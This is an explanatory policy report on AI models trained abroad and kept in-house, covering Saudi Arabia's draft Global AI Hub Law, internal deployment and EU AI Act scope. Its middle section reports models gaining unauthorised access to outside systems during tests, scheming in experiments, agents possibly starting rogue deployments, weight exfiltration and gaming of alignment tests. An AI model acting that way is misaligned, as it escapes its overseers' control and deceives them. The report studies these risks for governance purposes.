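# AI models trained offshore and never released: where release-based rules stop, and what could cover them

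## What is the gap, and what does a foreign-jurisdiction data zone add to it?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a developer only once it sells a model or offers it to the public. Lawmakers took this design from product safety law, where it works well for toys and lifts, but it leaves a gap for AI. A developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house may have no obligations under such a law, and if it trains the model abroad, its home country's other laws may not apply either. In 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed hosting data centres where a foreign state's law would govern the contents, which might widen the gap.

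Suppose a company trains a large model in a data centre in the Gulf. Its staff use the model to write software and plan the next round of research, but nobody outside the company has access to it, and the company sells nothing. Can any government require the company to test the model for dangerous abilities, or to report an accident involving it?

The location is realistic. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer abundant cheap energy, while American projects face permitting hurdles and grid bottlenecks, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *If Compute is the New Oil*. Training also depends far less on location than answering users' queries does, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Distance delays answers to queries, but no users are waiting for answers during training. The obvious argument against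 the region is war, since Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

### From a training run to a release

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random. In a training run, thousands of chips feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. The company can then copy the file, store it, or send it over a network to another country without moving any chips, so it can train a model in one country and use it in another.

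Regulators who want to single out the largest models often count the arithmetic. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, for example the multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total over the whole run. (It is a quantity. Chip makers quote operations per second, which is a speed, and the abbreviations look almost the same.) For language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

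Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token: two to run the text through the model and four to calculate the corrections to the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just below the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier developers, and nine times the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

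After the training run, the company can store the weights without using them, or it can let its own staff use the model, which is internal deployment. It can also supply the model to a few chosen outside organisations, such as security firms that will use it to look for faults in their own software. This is a restricted release, and it already takes the model outside the developer. In a general release, the company publishes the weights or sells access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines. The company in the Gulf has stopped at internal deployment, so its model is an unreleased model, as it would be if the company had only stored the weights.

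### Trigger, threshold and jurisdictional link

A legal duty on the company has a trigger, a threshold and a jurisdictional link. The trigger is the event that makes the duty begin, such as starting a training run, using a model internally or releasing it. The threshold is a size test, usually based on compute or revenue, that determines which models or companies the duty covers. The jurisdictional link is the connection that lets a state's law apply. It may be conduct in the state, the company's nationality, its business or users there, or effects on people there.

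A rule applies only if its trigger, its threshold and its link to the state are all met, and any one of them can fail alone. Suppose the company's home state requires safety tests for every model above 10^25 FLOP that a local company trains, with the tests due at release. The company is local and its model is large enough, but it never releases the model, so the trigger fails. Suppose instead that the duty begins with the training run and covers only local companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. The company has trained a model, but it has no revenue because it sells nothing, so it falls below the threshold. Or suppose a neighbouring state's statute has a training trigger and no revenue test, but covers only training on that state's own soil. The run took place in the Gulf, so the link is missing.

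Fixing one part does not fix another. Halving the compute threshold in the home state's statute would not bring the company under it, because the model's size is not why the statute doesn't apply. A data zone under foreign law changes only the jurisdictional link, meaning which state's law applies. It cannot make a rule that takes effect at release take effect at training instead.

### Why product law begins at the market

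A developer meets the market-entry trigger only by supplying a model or system to a market or offering it to the public. The trigger comes from the law on ordinary goods. A toy or a pressure cooker must meet EU safety rules by the time its maker first supplies it on the EU market. EU lawyers call this first supply "placing on the market", and the AI Act, which belongs to the same family of legislation, adopted the term.

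For goods, it makes sense to apply the rules at first supply. A toy with a toxic coating hurts no child while it sits in the factory, and the maker can still scrap it. First supply is also fairly easy to observe, and its date determines which version of the rules applies. European inspectors have no right to enter a factory on another continent, but customs officers can stop its goods at the border and the authorities can hold an importer responsible. The EU also has a constitutional reason, since much of its product legislation rests on the power to harmonise rules for the internal market, which gives it little basis for regulating something that never enters that market.

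This reasoning assumes that the danger travels with the product to the customer. Where the danger is at the producer's own site, lawmakers have long used other triggers. EU rules on major industrial accidents, for example, apply to a chemical site because of the quantity of dangerous substances on it, whether or not the operator sells any. Like the chemical site, a model that writes code inside its developer's network, or whose weights a thief could copy, can cause harm before anyone has bought it. The AI Act goes somewhat beyond sale by also covering AI systems put into service for the provider's own use in the Union, but that does not include a provider's own use in an office in Riyadh.

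### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Until recently, the law of the country where a model was trained applied by default. Brookings describes the usual arrangement, in which infrastructure in a foreign country operates under the local legal system and the local government may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. The Saudi proposal would change that default.

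On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's telecoms and cloud regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), opened a one-month consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. After years of Russian cyberattacks, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of critical state data in Luxembourg, and Monaco followed in 2021. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to host such centres for others. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) traces how the idea changed from a defence for threatened states into a service that host countries sell. In its announcement, the Saudi regulator named major AI and cloud computing companies as the target of two of the draft's three hub models (CST, 2025).

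A "hub" under the draft is a whole data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked part of one. Commentaries on the draft from three law firms, Clyde & Co (*Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025), CMS (*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025) and Reed Smith, agree on most of the outline.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
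| Who runs it | The foreign government (the "guest country") | A private operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| For whom | The guest country alone | The operator itself or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Agreement | A bilateral agreement between the two states | An agreement with the guest country and another with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state; a bilateral agreement is not essential |
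| Whose law | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customer content, that of the state where the customer has its domicile or incorporation |

The company in the opening case could use a private hub only if it trained the model for a government. An extended hub fits it best, because the draft law lets an operator there host for itself, according to both Clyde & Co and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The company would need its home state, or another state, to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and take responsibility for the company's conduct. A virtual hub would be easier to enter, because the company would be an ordinary customer of a Saudi provider. The law of the country where the company is incorporated would apply to its content in the Saudi data center.

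It is less clear than the table suggests how much of Saudi law guest-country law replaces in an extended hub. According to a business newsletter's summary, EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law, and the guest country's rules cover only the data in it. Clyde & Co says guest-country law also governs the operator's services. In its article-by-article review of the draft, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), Al Tamimi & Company notes that operators outside the extended hub stay under Saudi law unless they have an exemption. That provision would be odd if operators inside the hub were under Saudi law anyway, so Clyde & Co's reading seems better. This is still an inference, and CMS also finds the wording on privileges for extended hubs unclear.

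Saudi Arabia would keep considerable powers however the law is read. Its officials could enter a private hub in an emergency such as a fire, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, and the same provisions would apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. A "competent authority", which the Council of Ministers has yet to name, would approve operators and providers, keep a register of all hubs and monitor whether they meet international standards for security, privacy and lawful conduct. Saudi authorities would have a broader reserve power over virtual hubs. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a clause that lets them act where they reasonably consider that hosting or processing content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom "or any other state". The Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement to protect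 national security or sovereignty, or when diplomatic relations cease. After a virtual hub is terminated, the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers can move out. The bilateral agreement would set this period for private and extended hubs.

These powers allow an authority to intervene, but they do not require a developer to evaluate a model or to tell anyone that a training run has begun. An authority that does not know about a run has no reason to use them. The approval stage may be more promising because the competent authority could try to include safety conditions in an operator's agreement, but the commentaries do not describe any such condition in the draft.

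The law is still a draft and has no legal force. According to Reed Smith, it would take effect 60 days after publication in the Official Gazette, and there is no public sign that this has happened. The timeline in *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, ends with the close of the consultation on 14 May 2025. According to an undated CMS country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the Kingdom has not enacted the draft. Nighat, writing on 27 August 2026, still calls it a draft.

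### Would guest-country law include AI safety duties?

"The laws of the guest country" could mean all of that country's laws or only its data laws. If it means only data laws, the guest country's rules on privacy, access and disclosure would apply in a hub, but any AI safety rules would not.

Some lawyers take the broad view. Nils Rauer, a specialist in AI law at Pinsent Masons, expects a hub to let the EU's data protection regulation, Data Act and AI Act apply without a complicated procedure. CMS and Clyde & Co, in their summaries of private and extended hubs, also refer to the guest country's laws without limiting them to particular subjects.

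Most of the detail suggests otherwise, at least for virtual hubs. The foreign state has exclusive jurisdiction there over "customer content", meaning the software, data, text, images and other material that customers store or process in the hub. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describes virtual hubs as under Saudi jurisdiction, with foreign law applying to data handling. Weights are data and training code is software, so a foreign court could presumably order the provider to preserve or hand over either. O'Connell lists orders of this kind. But a duty to test a model before staff use it governs the developer's conduct, and jurisdiction over a file does not obviously extend to that conduct.

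For extended hubs, the draft would make the guest country answerable for its operators' compliance with relevant laws and with best practice in data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services. "Relevant laws" might include an AI statute, but AI is not among the named fields. CMS observes that the word "AI" appears only in the draft's title, and its country guide says the draft "does not regulate AI systems or model governance". In *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, Ghosh, Wade and Brown similarly ask whether sector-specific rules would apply when, for example, a bank outsources a critical function to a data embassy. If lawyers cannot tell whether banking supervision would apply alongside data law, they can hardly assume that AI safety duties would.

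The history of data embassies probably explains the slant. Estonia wanted its land and business registers to survive an invasion, and the legal question was who could read or seize the copies held in Luxembourg. Nobody was asking what an AI model trained there might be able to do.

The states concerned could settle this in their bilateral agreement. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which offers a model framework for such arrangements, recommends that agreements spell out how home-country law governs data in the centre. It separately recommends that organisations commission independent audits and AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the workload. Both recommendations are advisory, so a government that wanted to impose binding duties on a training run in a hub would have to write them into the agreement or already have them in its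 own law.

Even on the broad reading, an imported statute keeps its own trigger and territorial limits. If it applies only to models on the guest country's market, Riyadh's agreement to recognise it does not extend it to other models. Ghosh and colleagues write that a data embassy would count as part of the home country's territory, which might help with a statute that covers conduct on national soil. But under diplomatic law, real embassies remain the host's territory, though they are protected against entry, and the other commentaries on the draft describe a choice of governing law and courts, not a transfer of territory.

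### Between two laws

If the company trains its model in an extended hub with its home state as the guest country, and Clyde & Co's reading is right, the guest country's law applies in place of Saudi law. But that country's AI statute applies only once a model is released, and the company releases nothing, so neither state imposes a safety duty on the training run. The same could happen in a virtual hub if Saudi authorities treat the run as the customer's content and leave it to the foreign state.

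This is a legal possibility under a draft. The zone's effect would also be limited for now, because the host can only exempt it from rules that exist. According to CMS's guide, Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific statute, and its data and AI authority's guidelines are not binding unless another law makes them enforceable. A company that trained its model in an ordinary Saudi data centre would therefore also face few AI safety duties from the host. Personal data, cybersecurity and cloud rules would still apply, but none of them addresses what the model can do.

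The draft would matter more if Saudi Arabia tightened its own law, which it has started to do. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Policy, open for consultation from April to June 2026, that includes obligations for both developers and users, risk tiers, system registration, and audits. A non-binding National AI Risk Management Framework followed in July, and DGA Group expects binding instruments later. A hub agreement signed before those instruments are in place might leave a developer exempt from rules that Saudi Arabia later applies to everyone else. Saudi Arabia could avoid that by keeping authority over AI safety in each agreement.

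A hub might narrow the gap. Suppose the guest country's statute applies from the start of training, but only to training at home. It would not cover a run in an ordinary Riyadh data centre. If the bilateral agreement extended the statute to the hub, and the guest country's legislature allowed the extension, the same run in the hub would have a regulator. The guest government would also know that the operator exists, having vouched for it. The effect of a foreign-jurisdiction data zone on the gap therefore depends mostly on what triggers the law it imports. If the trigger is market entry, the zone removes a potential regulator without replacing it.

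The United Arab Emirates has similar plans. The Emirati technology company G42 introduced a "Digital Embassies" framework in January 2026, which Informa Connect describes as agreements between governments that settle jurisdiction in advance. Saudi Arabia can also obtain the hardware. In May 2025 Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips there, the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years, Computer Weekly reported. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, an assumed round figure, 18,000 of them would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days. The country's total data-centre capacity has grown from under 80 megawatts to more than 440, according to the Saudi technology ministry, MCIT (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon and the state-owned company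 HUMAIN plan up to 50 megawatts by 2028 in what it calls the Kingdom's first AI Zone, a name that does not correspond to any of the draft's hubs.

No frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, is publicly known to have been trained in a data zone under foreign law. None can have been trained in a hub under the Saudi draft law, because the law that would create the hubs is not in force. The evidence that none was trained in other zones is weaker. Nighat's account of data embassies from Estonia to Bahrain covers government records and public services and does not mention model training. In August 2026, Brookings still used the words "if realized" about the frontier data centres that the United States had agreed with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. However, developers seldom publish where they train a model, and one that meant to keep the model to itself would have even less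 reason to.

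## What do unreleased models do inside the companies that train them?

Unreleased models write software, run experiments and help build the next generation of models. In 2026 they also produced new results in theoretical computer science and cryptography. Because the leading American companies already use them for important work, a law that starts at release misses more than the risk of theft.

### How a model in-house differs from one on sale

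A company that sells access to a model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its output and restricts what customers may do. It removes many of these safeguards for internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that frontier developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An unrestricted model is more useful for research, and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect pressure to weaken safeguards on internal models, since safeguards often make a model less capable. The company's reputation is also less at risk when no customer sees the model's faults.

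An in-house model can also have more access than a released one. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, but a research model may read the private codebase, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. Stix and colleagues say there is no public evidence on what permissions companies grant. They discuss models that are allowed to change their own training or oversight, but only as a possibility.

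Users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors look for faults in a public model, and the company often fixes what they find. When a model stays in-house, the company hears only from its own staff. No customers need a stable version, so engineers can keep retraining the model and connecting it to other systems without a release that would prompt a new test.

Researchers worry most about companies using their models internally to build the next one. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude" and that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Nathan Calvin, a critic, gives a more recent figure in a list of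 complaints about Anthropic, which appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, but the list does not explain what leading a task means. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

### How long models stay in-house

The best-known figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Its speech model Voice Engine took longer, from late 2022 to early 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

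No comparable public figure seems to exist for the leading models of 2026, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its most capable model on that date was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally. The company judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which it had announced in June.

A company may have a good reason to delay a release. OpenAI used its Voice Engine prototype for safety research during the delay. But some models are never released. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that internal use can last for a model's whole life. Meta, for example, used its test-writing tool TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms, Instagram and Facebook. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably not release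 any model it trains before then.

Stix and colleagues expect more companies to keep models for internal use. A company that could automate its AI researchers, its scarcest staff, might gain more from faster research than from subscriptions, and every release gives competitors access to the model. However, the leading companies have kept selling models through 2026, presumably because they need the revenue. Even a short delay before release matters for the law, because a rule that starts at release would have imposed no duties during the six months GPT-4 was used internally.

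### What unreleased models produced in 2026

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two hypotheses on which computer scientists had built a good deal of theory. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps that grows with n², where n is the length of the list, and the hypothesis was that no method could have a smaller exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis set a similar limit of n³ for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

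The lower exponent saves almost nothing in practice, cutting the number of steps for a list of a billion numbers by less than 2%, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because specialists had treated the two limits as real barriers, and an internal Anthropic model produced the proof that they are not. The two authors then simplified and strengthened the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams.

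The cryptography findings have more direct consequences for the public. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

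The companies seem to have handled this responsibly. But they decided whom to tell and when, and a law that applies only after a model is released could not have required them to tell anyone. A thief who had copied the weights beforehand could presumably have used them to look for the same weaknesses.

Models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents involving Claude models. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

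In one of the four incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered someone else's system. Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The incident had apparently gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The incidents happened during tests, not everyday internal use, and people made the configuration error.

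### Why the risks do not begin at release

A powerful model can do harm before its owner releases it. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes several ways this could happen.

Theft is the simplest example because it does not require anyone in the company to use the model. A company can withdraw a released model that proves dangerous or stop staff from misusing one, but as METR points out, someone can steal the weights for as long as the company has them, unless its security is strong. So the risk applies even if the company in the Gulf only stores its model, and safety tests shortly before release do little to reduce it.

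Automated AI research is a risk because each model could help build a better one, which would then do more of the research on its successor. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow progress through public models and make rough forecasts. If companies kept their best models internal, governments would have less time to prepare. Human checks might also weaken, because engineers who now review a model's code could not keep up if it wrote far more. Research may speed up less than the number of artificial researchers suggests, because copying a model does not add the chips that experiments need.

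The model may also be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues such goals while appearing to be aligned. Researchers have seen frontier models do this in controlled experiments, though not competently. A scheming model could do more damage in-house than as a customer's chatbot because it may have access to the company's code and be working on its own successor, or on the safety research meant to catch the problem. METR adds that a misaligned model could try to copy its weights out of the company or win human supporters. A test just before release comes too late if the model has already misbehaved during training or internal use.

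Finally, a few executives or employees might be the only people with access to the most capable model, and might use it for their own ends. Stix and colleagues fear that such power could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. This is the most speculative of the four risks, since it requires a model far ahead of anyone else's. Stix and colleagues mention one small related case, in which the standing instructions for xAI's Grok 3 reportedly included one to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice this because Grok was a public model.

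### What METR found when it looked inside

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

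The companies took part voluntarily. Under the terms, any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher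 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. They agreed because the model's capability was limited. That reason matters more than the agreement itself, since limited capability protects the public only until someone trains a better model.

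METR looked separately at automated research. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. METR still thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But research can speed up a good deal before it is fully automated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility.

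By November METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is difficult for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

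Part of the difficulty is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do well on them. Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after the year's incidents. Other lapses were more ordinary. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one that Anthropic disclosed in August, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

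### The case for leaving internal use alone

An in-house model has few users, and the company knows who they are. If one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model to do serious harm, a public service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such people, while a company with 3,000 employees would probably have none. The employees are also experts, and they work on systems that the company controls. Release is therefore a sensible trigger for rules against mass misuse. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers.

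Regulating internal use could also slow research, including safety research. Engineers change in-house models constantly, and if every change required a formal assessment, they would run fewer experiments. A company often learns what a new model can do by letting its staff try it, and safety researchers need versions without the usual restrictions. Disclosing a model also raises the risk of theft, since thieves are less likely to go after one they have not heard of.

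Having few users reduces the risk of mass misuse, but it doesn't address theft or misalignment, where the danger comes from an outsider or from the model itself. For misalignment, what the model can access probably matters more than how many people use it. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use.

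Duties on internal use can slow research, which is a reason to design them carefully. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, which would exempt small experiments. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR now favours periodic reviews of a whole company over assessments of single models at release, and a periodic review need not delay each experiment. Anthropic already has a review process before internal deployment, so at least one large developer can manage the burden. But Calvin complains that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei, in Mowshowitz's summary, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

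## When does the EU AI Act cover a model that is never sold?

The European Union's AI Act can cover a model that its developer never sells if the model has some connection to the EU, such as engineers there who use it or a service there that depends on it, but it is uncertain how strong that connection must be. The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, so lawyers must infer whether the Act covers it from definitions that lawmakers wrote with products in mind. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the matter an open question, and no court is known to have ruled on it since.

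### Systems have two triggers and models have one

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any provider, wherever it is headquartered, that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service in the EU. A model becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act.

The Act can therefore start to apply to an AI system in two ways, but to a general-purpose model only when the model enters the market. This matters because the Act's duties on large-scale risk, such as evaluating a model, reporting serious incidents and guarding against theft, apply to general-purpose models.

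The triggers depend on definitions in Article 3. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. In shortened form:

- Article 3(3): a *provider* develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Payment is irrelevant.
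- Article 3(9): *placing on the market* is the first time that anyone makes the system or model available on the Union market.
- Article 3(10): *making available* means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", again with or without payment.
- Article 3(11): *putting into service* means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

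Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

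The Act mentions "own use" only in the definition for AI systems. On a literal reading, a developer that keeps its general-purpose model to itself never places it on the market, so the duties on such models never begin.

### Four arguments for covering internal use

Pistillo examines four phrases in Article 2(1) that might cover internal use. The simplest argument is that a company's own use of a system counts as "putting into service". If a company gives its Dublin engineers an in-house coding agent, it has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. The system must also serve its intended purpose, but the provider defines that purpose under the Act, and it can be in-house research.

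This argument fits the text well, and Kwon and Casper read the definition the same way. The meaning of "in the Union" is less certain. Use in a Riyadh office falls outside that phrase, but use by an engineer in Dublin who logs in to servers in Riyadh probably falls within it, because the definition refers to the place of use, not the location of the hardware.

A bolder argument is that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Pistillo takes the meaning of "commercial activity" from other EU law. The Commission's Blue Guide to product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation includes goods for use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that lets its EU staff use a model for their work would have placed it on the market.

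That reading would cover general-purpose models directly, but it fits the Act's wording poorly. People do not normally supply a market by using something themselves, and if own use counted as supply, lawmakers would have had little reason to add putting into service as a separate trigger. Pistillo has similar doubts, though he finds some support for the reading in the Commission's guidelines, which list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But he leaves out the half of the example that limits it to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

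The Act could also apply through Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers established or located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition does not require that the system came from someone else or was ever on sale. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer could become a deployer if its technical staff in the EU use its in-house tools.

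Finally, Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the Union. In Pistillo's example, a company runs a research agent abroad and shares the results with colleagues in the EU, who use them. On this reading, the Act could cover a company whose staff use the model only in the Gulf. Someone might even argue that code written by the model is "output used in the Union" once it is part of an app that Europeans use. A court would probably hesitate to go that far, since much of the world's software industry would then come under the Act.

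The arguments about own use, deployers and output all bring the AI system under the Act, but the Act imposes few requirements on most systems. According to the European Commission, a system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk nor subject to transparency rules carries no requirements. When it proposed the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of systems would be in this group. High-risk uses include some in employment, education and law enforcement. An in-house agent that writes code and plans experiments is not obviously high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models apply only to providers, so they do not bind a company that is only a deployer.

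### From the system to the model inside it

To reach the duties on dangerous capabilities, a lawyer has to get from the system to the general-purpose model. Pistillo does this with Recital 97. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains an EU law and has no binding force of its own. Recital 97 deals with a provider that builds its own model into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service. The model then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo's argument has four steps:

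1. The developer builds its general-purpose model into an in-house system by adding tools, permissions and an interface.
2. It supplies the system for its own use in the Union, which puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, the model now counts as placed on the market.
4. The developer is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model and has the duties that go with it.

Almost any useful in-house model would pass the first step, because an agent that automates research needs access to code, computing power and data. Kwon and Casper also expect this route to cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies. The European Commission repeats the recital's rule in its guidelines and does not restrict it to systems that outsiders use.

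Pistillo also argues from consistency. If the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to an in-house system built on a narrow model but not to one built on the most capable model in the world. That would be strange for a law concerned with systemic risk. But he concedes that this outcome might fit the Act's design, since the duties on general-purpose models are in some ways a lighter version of those on systems.

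The first of two serious objections concerns the status of recitals. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital may "cast light on" a legal rule, but Pistillo himself rejects a reading of Recital 109 because a recital cannot override the articles. An opponent could use the same principle against him. Article 2(1)(a) omits putting into service for general-purpose models, so a recital that treats it as equivalent to placing on the market arguably changes the rule instead of explaining it.

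The other objection relies on Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A company could argue that its research model is therefore not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so a recital about providers of such models cannot apply to it. Pistillo would answer that the model reached the market when the in-house system went into service, which ended the exclusion. Each side assumes what it needs to prove, and the text does not settle whether the exclusion or the recital applies first.

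### The exemption for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also exempts a developer from duties for a model that it uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the European Commission's guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union (paragraph 53, last example).

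The recital and the guidelines are consistent, since internal use that falls outside the recital's exemption matches the guidelines' example. But the recital only lifts duties that would otherwise apply, whereas the guidelines treat the internal use itself as placing the model on the market. Under the guidelines, the Act can therefore cover a company with no staff in the EU. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's statement that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. If a company ran a model in Riyadh for that purpose, on posts by European users, it would be placing the model on the market in the Commission's view, even if no one outside the company could send the model a question.

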